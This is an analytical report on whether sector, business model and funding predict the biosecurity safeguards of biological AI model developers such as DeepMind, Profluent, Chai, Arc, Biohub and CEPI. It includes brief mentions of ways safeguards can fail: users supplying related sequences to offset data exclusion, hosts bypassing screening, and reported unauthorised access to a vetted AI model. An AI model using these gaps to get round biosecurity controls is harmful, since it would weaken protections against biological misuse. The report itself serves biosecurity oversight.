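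DeepMind gave a commercial reason for withholding AlphaFold 3's code. *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024), written by a doctoral student in computational protein engineering, quotes Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice president, as saying that the company had to avoid compromising the drug-discovery business of its spin-off, Isomorphic Labs. The editor-in-chief of *Nature* appeared to suggest that biosecurity was a reason for publishing the paper without the code, but Johnson found no statement from DeepMind giving that reason.

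Kohli also co-wrote the biosecurity paper, which concludes that AlphaFold 3 "can be safely released". This weakens the editor's explanation, though the paper accompanied a server launch and does not show that DeepMind then thought it safe to publish the weights. A journal editor who is told that a restriction is for safety should ask the developer to put that reason in writing.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and weights in November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Anyone can download the code, but researchers must apply for the weights. Applicants fill in a form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, with their name, country, organisational email address and employer, and provide a web page that confirms the employer exists. Google aims to reply within two or three business days and can refuse anyone. It puts a unique identifier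 in each applicant's weights file and records the download, which could help it trace a leaked copy.

These checks are at least as strict as those that Carter and Butchello recommend for full access to a low-risk model. However, the key rules on the form cover commercial use, training rival models and sharing the weights, and do not mention weapons or pathogens. A cancer researcher at a drug company cannot get the weights for work there, while someone at almost any noncommercial organisation can apply.

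If Google allowed commercial use, it might drop the form and would then no longer know who had the weights. On this evidence, the form mainly protects revenue and helps security as a side effect. The block on viral sequences would make sense under any licence, but it applies only to the server, not to downloaded weights.

### Isomorphic Labs and the bioresilience programme

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a more powerful system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). It more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases in a benchmark of unfamiliar proteins and drug molecules. The company's own drug designers use it every day.

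Isomorphic has no plans to reveal how its IsoDDE system works, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. The company has deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds, and has built versions of IsoDDE for work with its partners. These deals are a strong commercial reason for secrecy, and the IsoDDE announcement does not discuss misuse. Keeping the system private therefore does not count as a safeguard, although it keeps IsoDDE away from most people who might misuse it.

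That protection may not last. Gabriele Corso of Boltz told *Nature* that other developers can still make many improvements with data already available, and he called IsoDDE a baseline to match and pass. If a developer of open models matches it, Isomorphic's secrecy will only have delayed wider access to the capability.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic announced a joint biosecurity programme, described in Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026). Over the previous year, they had advanced more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups. AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* (2026) names several partners, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which plans to use AlphaFold 3 to help design antibodies against the virus family that includes Ebola.

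The most detailed safeguards in the programme are for Gemini, Google's frontier LLM. Google trains it to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers to flag risky activity as it happens, and analyses logs for subtler misuse. For IsoDDE, the announcement describes a unit that would use the engine to design treatments and other countermeasures during an outbreak. Such a unit could be very valuable, but it does not limit what an employee or partner could do with the engine. Someone who saw only the programme's name might credit Isomorphic with safeguards that Google applies to Gemini.

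Google also gives some researchers and governments access to models it does not offer to everyone. Under its safety framework, these count as "low-risk" restricted releases, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Helen King, a DeepMind vice president, told Axios that the company would not launch a model that had reached a critical level of capability without suitable protections, and that no model had yet reached that level. A promise about launches offers little assurance about a model a company uses only in house.

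Google's wider policy positions are harder to interpret. It supports the US Senate bill on DNA synthesis screening, which could make biological models safer for everyone. But other companies would pay most of the cost, so Google's support is weak evidence of what it would give up to protect its own models.

### Profluent

Profluent is a protein design company that grew out of a project funded by Salesforce. It licenses the proteins it designs, develops custom ones for partners, and offers selected partners access to its models. Its restrictions have varied widely between releases since 2024.

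In April 2024 Profluent released OpenCRISPR-1, a gene-editing protein it had designed with AI. It published the protein's sequence but not the model, according to *Profluent's OpenCRISPR-1* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The proposed licence ruled out editing human embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that children could inherit, producing plants that cannot reproduce, and any other purpose that scientists or doctors generally consider unethical. The firm calls this last test somewhat subjective, but it would presumably cover biological weapons.

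Profluent's *Gene Editing* gives ethical and safe use as the main reason for the free licence. However, only people who want to use the protein in commercial therapies have to sign it. Anyone can copy the sequence from the paper, and Profluent says tens of thousands of researchers had accessed it by July 2025. The licence also covers a single protein, so it does not count as a safeguard on a biological model.

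Mishcon de Reya points out that clauses of this kind conflict with a widely used definition of open-source software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, does not accept licences that forbid particular fields of use, so a developer cannot ban weapons research in its licence and still call its model open source under that definition. Companies that use openness to attract customers or contributors therefore have a reason to leave bans on misuse out of their licences, even if they are worried about it.

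In *Introducing ProGen3* (2025), by contrast, Profluent invited partners to license its molecules or apply for early access to an API. ProGen3 is a family of models that generate proteins. The largest version has 46 billion parameters and generated 59% more diverse proteins than the 3-billion-parameter version. Profluent published the weights of a 1-billion-parameter version under a licence that forbids commercial use.

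Profluent kept its most capable model for partners and gave away a smaller one, much as EvolutionaryScale did with ESM3. But EvolutionaryScale documented a filter on the training data of its free model, while Profluent mentioned no safeguards in its announcement of ProGen3. There, it presented the API as a way to do business with the company.

In November 2025, Profluent released the weights of E1, a family of models that predict the effects of mutations and help scientists study protein structure. The paper *E1*, by Jain, Beazer and colleagues, offers all three sizes free for research and commercial use and does not discuss misuse. This may be partly because E1 does not generate proteins the way ProGen3 does, but its results on viruses still deserved some discussion.

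A user can give E1 a protein on its own or together with related proteins. Jain and colleagues measured how well its predictions matched the ranking of mutations in laboratory experiments, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Adding related proteins raised the largest model's score from 0.25 to 0.50 for viral proteins, but only from 0.48 to 0.49 for human proteins.

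Data exclusion may therefore protect less in models of this type, because users can supply some of the missing information themselves. Jain and colleagues did not test a version trained without viruses, so it is unclear how much protection would remain. The scores also measure predictions about mutations in experiments, which are far from a working pathogen.

Profluent's restrictions follow commercial value more closely than risk. The company attaches ethical conditions to one gene editor, reserves its largest model for partners, and gives away other models, which may help bring in customers for its custom work. Knowing how Profluent earns money would have helped a funder predict which model it would hold back, but not whether it would assess that model for misuse.

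### Chai Discovery

Chai Discovery also published its first model, Chai-1, which predicts protein structures, and restricted its second. Chai Discovery's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) prohibits certain uses and applies to downloaded copies, the company's web portal, the model's outputs and anything people derive from them. It is part of the model's licence, so it covers more than the terms of a typical website. But Chai can monitor only its own portal, so for downloaded copies the policy mostly gives the company a legal claim after someone else discovers a violation.

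In June 2025 Chai Discovery introduced Chai-2, which designs antibodies and succeeds in roughly 15% to 20% of attempts, according to TBPN Digest's *Chai Discovery launches Chi 2* (2025), a summary of an interview with the company. Chai Discovery announced early access for selected partners only. *Chai-2 Redefines Antibody Discovery*, a blog post by another company, Medvolt, describes a "Responsible Deployment Framework" under which Chai favours low-risk applications that benefit health.

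If Chai turns away applicants whose projects look dangerous, the framework is a safeguard. Medvolt's description is second-hand and leaves out who reviews the projects and what they would refuse, so a funder should ask Chai for the framework itself.

There are also commercial reasons to restrict Chai-2. According to TBPN Digest, Chai Discovery had not decided whether to sell access to its models or develop drugs itself, and publishing the weights would have made both harder. In June 2026, it offered selected companies a free trial of its tools for designing small proteins through TuneLab, a programme run by the drug company Eli Lilly. Participants need a further licence before they optimise or test a design for drug development. That condition protects Chai's income and has no obvious connection to preventing misuse.

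It is hard to tell why Chai moved from open access for Chai-1 to restricted access for Chai-2. Chai-2 is more capable and more valuable, and it designs new molecules, whereas Chai-1 predicts structures. The company could have restricted access because it worried about misuse or because it worried about competitors.

### Hosting platforms and GPT-Rosalind

Tamarind Bio sells convenient access to models that others developed. The company announced in *ESMFold2 and ESM-C* that it was offering both of Biohub's new models on the day they were released, through a website, an API and an AI agent. Customers can combine them with more than 300 other design workflows and train models further on their own data. The platform also offers Profluent's E1.

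Tamarind's hosting of ESMC weakens the screening on Biohub's own platform, because people who lack the hardware to run the model themselves can use Tamarind, where Biohub's screening does not apply. The launch announcement does not mention any screening, though Tamarind's protein design agent has instructions about the misuse of binders. A funder that pays a developer to screen requests should therefore find out which other companies will host the model.

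Carter and Butchello recommend monitoring further training when a host offers it through an API, because a customer's data could give a model new and riskier capabilities. Checking what a customer types into the finished model would miss this. But customers would be less willing to accept checks on their training data, which may include a drug company's most valuable secrets.

One advantage of large hosts is that they can spread the cost of screening over many models. Suppose a platform runs 50,000 jobs a month and its software flags 1% of them. If each flagged job takes a reviewer ten minutes, the reviews take about 83 hours a month, roughly half of one person's job. A successful company can afford that, but it would be a serious burden for a laboratory that hosts a single model.

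A platform that screens could still lose customers to one that does not, because both can offer the same open models. If all the main hosts adopted similar checks, none would lose much business. Standards bodies therefore have good reason to work with hosts as a group, although customers with enough hardware could still run open models themselves.

OpenAI faces less of this pressure with GPT-Rosalind, a frontier LLM specialised for biology and drug discovery, because nobody else can host it. Teran reports that OpenAI released it in April 2026 through a trusted access programme, with early partners including Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific. An accompanying plugin connects OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. Vetting users therefore limits who gets help with complicated biological work, even though many of the tools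 are available elsewhere.

These early partners are also the sort of customers a sales team would choose. The important test is how OpenAI treats a small, unfamiliar laboratory that can pay, or a large customer with a worrying project, and a list of partners doesn't show this. Vetting can also fail. Teran mentions reports that unauthorised people gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview within days of the company limiting it to vetted cybersecurity partners.

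### How well business models predict safeguards

The next table applies the three questions to the main examples. "Unclear" means that the public descriptions discussed here do not settle the matter.

| Restriction | Does it name misuse? | Does anyone check users? | Would it survive free commercial use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 server's block on viral sequences | Yes | No, it checks requests | Yes |
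| AlphaFold 3 application form for weights | Not in its key rules | Yes | Probably not |
| OpenCRISPR-1 licence | Yes, as unethical use | Only those who sign | Yes, it already allows commercial use |
| ProGen3 early access | Not in the announcement | Profluent selects partners | Probably not |
| Chai-2 early access | Yes, according to Medvolt | Chai selects partners | Unclear |
| GPT-Rosalind trusted access | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
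| Screening on Biohub's platform | Yes | It checks requests, and staff review applications for fuller access | Yes, the platform is already free |

Companies with similar business models differ widely in their biosecurity safeguards. EvolutionaryScale, Boltz, Profluent, Chai and OpenAI have all sold access to models or planned to. EvolutionaryScale filtered the data for its open model, and OpenAI vets users of GPT-Rosalind. Chai reportedly considers biosafety when it chooses partners. Boltz's API terms contain nothing specific to biosecurity, and neither Profluent's ProGen3 announcement nor its E1 paper describes a safeguard. These five well-known companies are not a representative sample, but they show that selling access does not reliably lead to safeguards.

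Developers with different business models also sometimes adopt similar safeguards. Arc sells nothing and EvolutionaryScale sold access, but both removed viruses from the training data of models whose weights they published. Biohub gives its models away and DeepMind was protecting a spin-off's drug business, but both documented server-side measures against hazardous sequences and released weights that people can run without those measures.

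How a company earns money is a better guide to which models it will keep private. Isomorphic, Profluent, Chai and EvolutionaryScale all restricted their most valuable models, and three of them published a smaller or earlier one. A funder can reasonably expect other companies that sell access or design drugs to restrict their most valuable models too. But a company may later publish a restricted model if a competitor catches up or a new owner no longer needs the income.

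These commercial restrictions could still make safeguards easier to add. Google already collects the name and employer of everyone who applies for the AlphaFold 3 weights. Adding a question about the planned research to the application form, and a rule against harmful uses to its key conditions, would take much less work than building a new system. Chai and Profluent already choose their partners, so they could have a biosecurity expert review unusual projects. A university laboratory that posts its weights online would have to create such a process from scratch.

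### Public benefit status

Among these developers, public benefit corporation status did not clearly predict safeguards, even though such companies' charters name a purpose besides profit. EvolutionaryScale and Boltz both had this status and sold access to protein models, but only EvolutionaryScale documented a safeguard in the material discussed here. DeepMind belongs to Google, an ordinary for-profit company, and published a more detailed risk assessment than either.

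People can also easily mistake the status for something stronger, such as non-profit status. The *Nature* article on IsoDDE calls Boltz a "non-profit company", although Boltz has investors and can make a profit. A reader who relied on that description would group Boltz with Arc and Biohub.

A charter's stated purpose may matter more than the status itself. Boltz's stated purpose favours access. A charter that named preventing biological misuse as a purpose would give directors a clearer reason to spend money on screening or turn down a paying customer.

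## Judging by who pays for the work

A developer that sells nothing still needs someone to pay for its staff and computers. That funder can set conditions, for example by withholding part of a grant until the developer has documented a risk assessment. It can also provide the money, staff or computing power for safeguards that the developer could not otherwise run.

Having the resources to adopt a safeguard is not enough to persuade scientists who see no point in it. A funder's condition might change what they do, but if the funder provides no money to meet it, they may comply only nominally or find another funder. Labels such as "government-funded" don't show what conditions the funder sets or how much spare money the developer has.

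### Six organisations that considered managed access

The case studies behind NTI's framework for managed access contain evidence on both. Carter and Butchello interviewed people at six unnamed organisations that had restricted access to a model, dataset or other tool, or were considering it.

| Organisation | Resources for managing access | Who decides on restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Small international organisation with a tool for testing DNA synthesis screening | Expects legal fees and staff time for checking each user | The organisation |
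| Small foundation that shares biological datasets | Reported legal fees, hosting fees and administrative work | The foundation, largely to suit the scientists who contribute data |
| US national laboratory working on biodefence | No problem | Funders generally decide who needs vetting |
| International vaccine funder | Main difficulty was governance across countries | The funder, which plans contract terms for its collaborators |
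| Funder and developer of biological models | Main difficulty was a lack of guidance | The organisation |
| US national laboratory with an epidemic model | No significant problem | The government sponsor |

Money was a problem mainly for the two smallest organisations. The foundation spent a lot of time and legal fees on its access strategy, partly because its data contributors wanted different licence terms. It has mostly dealt with people it already knew, so it has not yet had to pay for formal checks on users.

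The clearest conditions came from the national laboratories' sponsors. At the biodefence laboratory, funders generally decide who needs vetting, and the laboratory does the checking. It has published some datasets and tools in full and plans to share its generative design systems with vetted collaborators. Outsiders can use the systems that combine AI with experiments only in person and under supervision. The group with the epidemic model thought that deciding on access would have been much harder without its sponsor's instruction. Sponsors' conditions can therefore help developers who lack the expertise to make such decisions themselves.

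The case studies draw on only six interviews, all with people who had already adopted or considered managed access. They leave out laboratories that never considered it, so they cannot show whether money or conditions lead developers to adopt safeguards. They are more useful for showing what hinders developers who want to adopt safeguards. The vaccine funder and the funder-developer both lacked an established method for judging risk, and more money alone would not have settled which models to restrict.

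Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing for hosting models, but only to developers who follow suitable managed access procedures. This might be harder for a government than for a charity. One interviewee warned that some scientists may not want to identify themselves to a platform, for fear that their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts.

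### Government money

Governments can attach strict conditions to research grants. A July policy from the United States Government (2026) bars federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways, such as helping it spread or resist vaccines, if the results could seriously harm society. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal might include such experiments. Scientists and institutions that fail to recognise and report them can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions that take federal money must also report such experiments when someone else pays for them.

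These conditions mostly don't apply to biological models. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it produces designs for new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. Suppose a university group uses a federal grant to train a model that suggests changes to a virus's surface proteins. It could publish the weights without breaching the prohibition. If the group then sought federal money to make one of the viruses, and that work might meet the definition of dangerous research, the proposal would need an independent review. But someone with no federal grant could download the same weights and make the virus without that review.

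The exemption may not last, because the White House's science office is to convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Funding agencies also have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes another funding condition, which the White House announced in November 2026. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check customers and sequences. The condition applies to suppliers and buyers, but not necessarily to the developers of design tools.

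A public funder can restrict the sharing of model weights. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) treats a generative model trained on controlled-access human genomes, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. It warns that sharing such a model could disclose the genomes and breach the terms of access. The rule applies to anyone who uses the data, whoever funds their research. It protects privacy, so it is not a biosecurity safeguard, but a similar clause could cover models trained on sensitive data about dangerous viruses.

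Public money can also pay for developing safeguards. In May, for example, the U.S. Department of State (2026) invited proposals for safeguards, guidelines and tools to reduce the misuse of chemical and biological AI models. If the resulting tools are good, developers who never received a grant may use them too.

Publicly funded laboratories also differ in how freely they share their tools. The biodefence laboratory restricts some of its tools, whereas the developers of Protein Set Transformer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a state university, assessed their model's risks and then released its code and weights to everyone. The comparison is loose, because state universities also receive private money and the two groups built different tools. Public data cannot show which case is more typical, and Epoch AI did not record who paid for each model.

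### CEPI

CEPI, the international vaccine funder, comes closest to making safeguards a condition of funding for biological models. Its *AI tool risk identification* (2026) is a form on which applicants whose projects include developing an AI tool must assess the risks and describe any safety measures. They rate, from 1 to 4, how much the tool could help an expert cause harm, how much it could help a non-expert, and how autonomously it works. They also state who will have access, whether they filtered the training data, and who will test the tool.

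Applicants who plan to make a tool fully open-source must justify that choice, whereas scientists who publish in journals more often have to justify withholding something.

CEPI can reject a proposal and may require managed access. It may also require an outside evaluation if the risk is high or uncertain. In some cases, it may pay for work to reduce the risk. This could greatly help a small laboratory, which might otherwise have to fund a safeguard from its research budget.

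CEPI's form firmly requires applicants only to assess the risks and describe any safety measures. No score makes managed access compulsory, so an applicant with a good case for open release could win a grant without adopting any safeguard. Applicants also rate their own tools and have an incentive to choose low scores, though CEPI's biosecurity and scientific staff review the answers. Because the form is a blank template, it doesn't show how often CEPI has made an applicant add a safeguard.

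The unnamed vaccine funder in the case studies closely resembles CEPI, and three CEPI staff are on Carter and Butchello's list of participants. If the funder is CEPI, the form may have resulted from the plans the interviewee described, and the form and the plans should not count as separate examples.

CEPI is also designing a trusted-access system for its own AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, which is meant to help scientists develop a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes tiers of access, with stricter checks on users for riskier data and tools. CEPI will use the same system to protect clinical data, human genomes and trade secrets, so biosecurity does not have to justify the whole cost. It also plans to use an AI agent to watch for signs of misuse. Technical development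 was only beginning when Carter and Olsen wrote, so these measures do not yet count as safeguards.

Guidance for other funders mostly concerns laboratory work. NTI, which organised a pledge by research funders to promote biosecurity, says CEPI was among the first to sign. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) suggests reviewing proposals that involve, or could generate, highly transmissible and virulent agents. NTI's *Guidance for assessing biosecurity and biosafety risks* advises funders to assess risks and provide resources for safety, but it is about research with infectious agents and toxins. A funder could follow this advice carefully without ever asking the developer of a protein model about misuse.

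### Investors and donated computing

Investors' requirements are hard to know because their agreements are usually private. None of the cases discussed here includes a published biosecurity condition from an investor. Lack of money is a poor explanation for why Boltz's API terms have no clause on biological weapons, because adding one would have cost almost nothing. Funding might still help explain why only EvolutionaryScale has a documented safeguard, since its first round was about five times the $28 million that Boltz announced.

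A company that donates computing power may have more influence during a project than a donor who gives cash up front, because the developer depends on the company's machines. NVIDIA announced no biosecurity conditions when it supplied computing power for Evo 2.

A newer example is the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, a nonprofit that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies will provide credits and trusted access to their models. OpenAI will also provide computing, and Anthropic will provide technical support. The two companies could therefore supply up to two-thirds of the lab's initial backing, mostly in kind.

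The announcement includes no safeguards that the laboratory must adopt for models it builds. But a supplier that gives credits instead of cash usually still runs the model the credits pay for, so it can filter requests or suspend access. Those controls would not cover a biological model that the laboratory trained itself.

### Arc and Biohub

Arc and Biohub are both nonprofits that rely on wealthy donors, but their safeguards differ. Arc filtered Evo 2's training data, while Biohub's main documented safeguard is the screening on its hosted platform.

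Differences in computing power might explain part of this. Biohub plans to have 10,000 processors of its own by 2028, while the Arc Institute relied on NVIDIA's cloud for Evo 2. But Arc also launched a web interface, Evo Designer, and did not mention screening users' requests in its announcement. Since Arc could afford to offer a hosted tool, money was probably not the main reason. The type of model may have mattered more, because Evo 2 can generate whole genomes, which gave its developers a strong reason to worry about viruses in the training data.

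No public evidence suggests that donors required either safeguard. Arc says its scientists have complete freedom to pursue their own research agendas, which suggests that the team itself decided to exclude viruses. Biohub's main donors also founded it, so they could influence its policies without writing a condition into a grant. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the screening was the donors' idea or the safety team's.

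Philanthropic funding is therefore a weak predictor of which safeguards a developer will choose. It does not guarantee that a developer has enough resources either, since the small foundation in Carter and Butchello's case studies struggled with legal and hosting costs.

### Sentinel Bio's influence on the evidence

Philanthropy also pays for much of the research and guidance on safeguards. Sentinel Bio, a US philanthropy that works to prevent pandemics, funded both Epoch AI's database and NTI's managed access framework. It is working with CEPI to design access rules for the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, according to CEPI's *Securing The Pandemic Preparedness Engine*. It and the Frontier Model Forum are also funding a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices carry out expert-level biological tasks, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

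Some people are involved in several of these projects. Sentinel Bio's chief executive, Claire Qureshi, is listed among the experts who contributed to the NTI framework. Sarah Carter, who co-wrote the framework, also consults for CEPI.

None of this makes the findings wrong. Epoch AI owns its dataset, and other researchers can check the safeguard data against the original papers. But when Epoch AI, NTI and CEPI all draw attention to gaps in safeguards, they don't count as three fully independent sources. Any bias is more likely to affect which questions get studied than how researchers count safeguards. A philanthropy worried about pandemics has more reason to pay for a survey of missing safeguards than for a study of how much restrictions slow vaccine research.

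Other funders have interests too. Coefficient Giving, another philanthropic funder, supports work on evaluations and safeguards for AI in biology. NTI has also received money from OpenAI, though Scientific American could not establish how much. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind through the kind of vetted access that NTI recommends. Readers should know about this connection, though it does not show that the money affected NTI's advice.

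### Reading the terms of an award

The terms of an award probably matter more than the kind of funder. CEPI, for example, helped pay for a COVID-19 vaccine that the Institute for Protein Design developed with the South Korean company SK bioscience. The vaccine received its licence in 2022, years before CEPI published its form for AI tools. If the institute now asked CEPI to fund a new design model, it would have to assess the risks and justify any plan for open release. The same scientists at the same university might face neither requirement if they built a similar model with other funding.

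CEPI is the only funder discussed here with a published form that includes questions for model developers about misuse. Many other awards may have similar unpublished conditions, in which case funding would be a better predictor than it now appears, but it is also possible that hardly any do. A journal or standards body can ask an individual developer for the relevant terms of its award, which should show whether the money depends on a safeguard and whether anyone checks that it is in place.

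Screening has running costs, which a laboratory may be unable to pay once its grant ends. It might then shut the service down, or publish the weights so that other people can keep using the model. Data exclusion needs no further funding after training.

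## Combining the evidence to judge a developer

Sector, release strategy, business model and funding source describe the developer or its plans, but they don't cover how dangerous the model's subject is, how much attention the release attracts, whether anyone on the team knows about biosecurity, or when the model came out. Any of these other factors could explain a safeguard that seems to result from nonprofit ownership, for example.

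### Explanations outside the four predictors

A developer that works on viruses or whole genomes has more reason to worry than one that predicts how tightly a drug molecule binds. Small-molecule tools still carry some risk. Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool, and those for small molecules include designing new toxins and finding compounds that make a pathogen more harmful. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) recommends assessing each tool's capabilities, maturity and accessibility, because risk varies so much between tools.

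A hazardous subject doesn't reliably lead to safeguards, and it can rule out data exclusion, because a model for studying viruses needs viral data. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* introduces two such models, LV-3C and LV-5B, whose training data include human pathogens. The paper argues that they pose much less risk than Evo because they produce embeddings for analysis, not whole sequences. *Protein Set Transformer*, the paper on the Wisconsin model, supports a similar conclusion by reporting that only 0.2% of the model's training viruses infect humans and only 1% infect mammals. Both teams kept the human viruses in their training data and explained why they thought the risk was low.

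If one developer leaves viruses out of a general model, virologists may also have more reason to train their own specialised models. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces a model called LucaVirus, attributes the limited use of the ESM and Evo models in virology to both technical and biosafety challenges.

Prominence matters partly because other developers build on well-known models. Epoch AI found that 253 of its 1,196 models were fine-tuned versions of existing ones, and 58 of those started from ESM-2, which has no known safeguard. Developers also inherit safeguards. The Arc Institute says people have downloaded Evo 2's training dataset more than 48,000 times, and anyone who trains a model on that dataset alone gets Arc's exclusion of viruses without making any decision about misuse. It is therefore worth checking what a model was built from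 before crediting or blaming its developer.

Having specialist staff could also explain why some developers adopt safeguards, but it is hard to tell which came first. A biosecurity expert may persuade a team to filter its data, or a team that has already decided to filter may ask an expert to help. Carter and Butchello report that well-resourced developers in industry, nonprofits and government have assessed their own tools, each in an ad hoc way, while many other developers lack access to the expertise needed.

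A tool's release date affects what its developer could have been expected to do. Most of the 57 tools chosen for detailed assessment in the RAND and CLTR risk index had appeared in the 18 months before the research, according to Zakaria's presentation. But even developers of recent tools have had few rules to follow. Euronews (2026) reported in February that no universal framework governed the use of sensitive pathogen data in training, and that the data exclusions in Evo and ESM3 were voluntary. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends a shared process for deciding which data need protection, so that developers no longer decide alone. If governments make such a process compulsory, excluding data will be weaker evidence of a developer's own willingness to act.

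### Twelve releases compared

The table lists twelve releases from earlier sections, roughly by date. "Not stated" means the public documents discussed there do not settle the entry. "None found" means those documents describe no measure that meets the definition of a safeguard, though one may still exist.

| Release | Sector | Release strategy | Business model | Funding source | Subject | Biosecurity specialists | Documented safeguard |
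|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (2022) | Company | Weights | Gave it away | Parent company | Proteins | Not stated | None found |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Company | Hosted, weights on application | Protects a spin-off's drug business | Parent company | Molecular structures | Yes | Server blocks some viral proteins |
| ESM3-open (2024) | Company | Weights, larger versions hosted | Sells access | Investors | Proteins | Not stated | Data exclusion |
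| Protein Set Transformer (by 2024) | University | Weights | Gave it away | Not stated | Viruses | Outside experts | None found, but assessed risk |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Mixed, led by a nonprofit | Weights and hosted | Gives it away | Philanthropy, with computing from NVIDIA | Genomes | Yes | Data exclusion |
| ProGen3 (2025) | Company | Small version's weights, API for partners | Sells designs and access | Not stated | Proteins | Not stated | None found |
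| Chai-2 (2025) | Company | Selected partners | Undecided at launch | Not stated | Antibodies | Not stated | Second-hand report only |
| E1 (2025) | Company | Weights | Sells designs and access | Not stated | Protein mutations | Not stated | None found |
| RFdiffusion3 (2025) | University | Open-source software | Gives it away | Not stated | Protein design | Not stated | Not stated |
| IsoDDE (2026) | Company | Unreleased | Designs drugs | Not stated | Proteins and drug molecules | Not stated | None found |
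| ESMC (2026) | Nonprofit | Weights and hosted | Gives it away | Philanthropy | Proteins | Yes | Screening on its own platform |
| Boltz-2 (as sold in 2026) | Company | Weights and hosted | Sells access | Investors | Structures and binding | Not stated | None found in its terms |

*Protein Set Transformer* confirms that the AlphaFold 3 server blocks predictions for certain viral proteins, so the entry for AlphaFold 3 is no longer based only on DeepMind's plans.

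Excluding Chai-2 and RFdiffusion3, whose safeguards are unclear, four of the ten remaining releases have a documented safeguard. The next table shows a simple rule based on each column and how often that rule gives the right answer. Each count excludes releases whose entry in that column is "not stated".

| Basis | Rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nobody adopts a safeguard | 6 of 10 |
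| Sector | Companies adopt one, others do not | 3 of 10 |
| Release strategy | Developers that host the model for outsiders adopt one | 8 of 10 |
| Business model | Developers that sell access adopt one | 4 of 10 |
| Funding source | Developers with philanthropic money adopt one | 4 of 6 |
| Hazard of subject | Developers of genome and virus models adopt one | 6 of 10 |
| Specialist staff | Developers with biosecurity advice adopt one | 3 of 4 |

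The sector rule does worse than assuming that nobody adopts a safeguard. The opposite rule, that companies do not adopt safeguards and everyone else does, would get seven predictions right. Nothing else in the evidence suggests that companies are especially unwilling to adopt safeguards, so this result is a good reason to distrust small counts.

The hosting rule scores best, but its score overstates its strength. Evo 2 and ESM3-open count in its favour, although their safeguard is a data filter, which works without a host. The score would also fall to seven if Meta's hosting of ESMFold, a companion to ESM-2, were counted. Another plausible rule based on release strategy, that developers who restrict their best weights adopt safeguards, gets only six right.

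Using specialists or funding to predict safeguards works no better than guessing that everyone in those smaller groups has one. Treating every "not stated" entry for specialists as "no" would raise that score to eight of ten, but the improvement could come from how people write papers. A team that describes a safeguard will often thank its advisers in the same passage, while a team that never discusses misuse has no reason to mention advisers. Release dates do not help much either, because four of the eight releases known to have come after the March 2024 commitments on protein design have a safeguard.

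These counts illustrate how to compare predictors, but they don't estimate how well each one works. The twelve releases are included because people wrote a lot about them. Four of the ten usable cases have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the models in Epoch AI's database that are not frontier LLMs. In that larger group, always guessing that a developer has no documented safeguard would be right more than 98% of the time. The cases also overlap, since many of the same people built ESM-2, ESM3 and ESMC, and one company built both ProGen3 and E1.

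### The 2024 commitments

A public promise might be a better sign of willingness than any of these columns. The best-known promise in this field is *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), which grew out of a summit at the Institute for Protein Design in October 2023. According to GeekWire (2024), the organisers modelled the summit on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA.

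The statement contains ten commitments. Besides evaluating their software, signatories agree to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, report concerning research, and communicate the risks of their work. Each commitment comes with suggestions for carrying it out, which signatories can adapt to their circumstances. The statement also makes openness the starting point for decisions about release and warns against overstating risks to justify limiting open science. A scientist can therefore cite it to defend publishing a model's weights.

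Of the statement's 186 signatories in April 2025, about 120 listed only a university as their employer. Another 43 listed at least one company or investment firm, and most of the rest worked at research institutes or government laboratories. Some of the listed affiliations are misleading. Alex Rives and Zeming Lin appear under New York University, although they built ESM3 at EvolutionaryScale, a company that introduced the model three months after the statement came out. No Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signatories, but two had signed by April 2025.

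Scientists sign the commitments as individuals. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) explains that a signature does not imply an employer's endorsement, and the organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce the commitments. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* invites senior researchers to sign, so a doctoral student who later founds a company may be missing from the list. For example, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola, the senior MIT scientists on the Boltz-2 paper, are on the list, but none of Boltz's three founders is.

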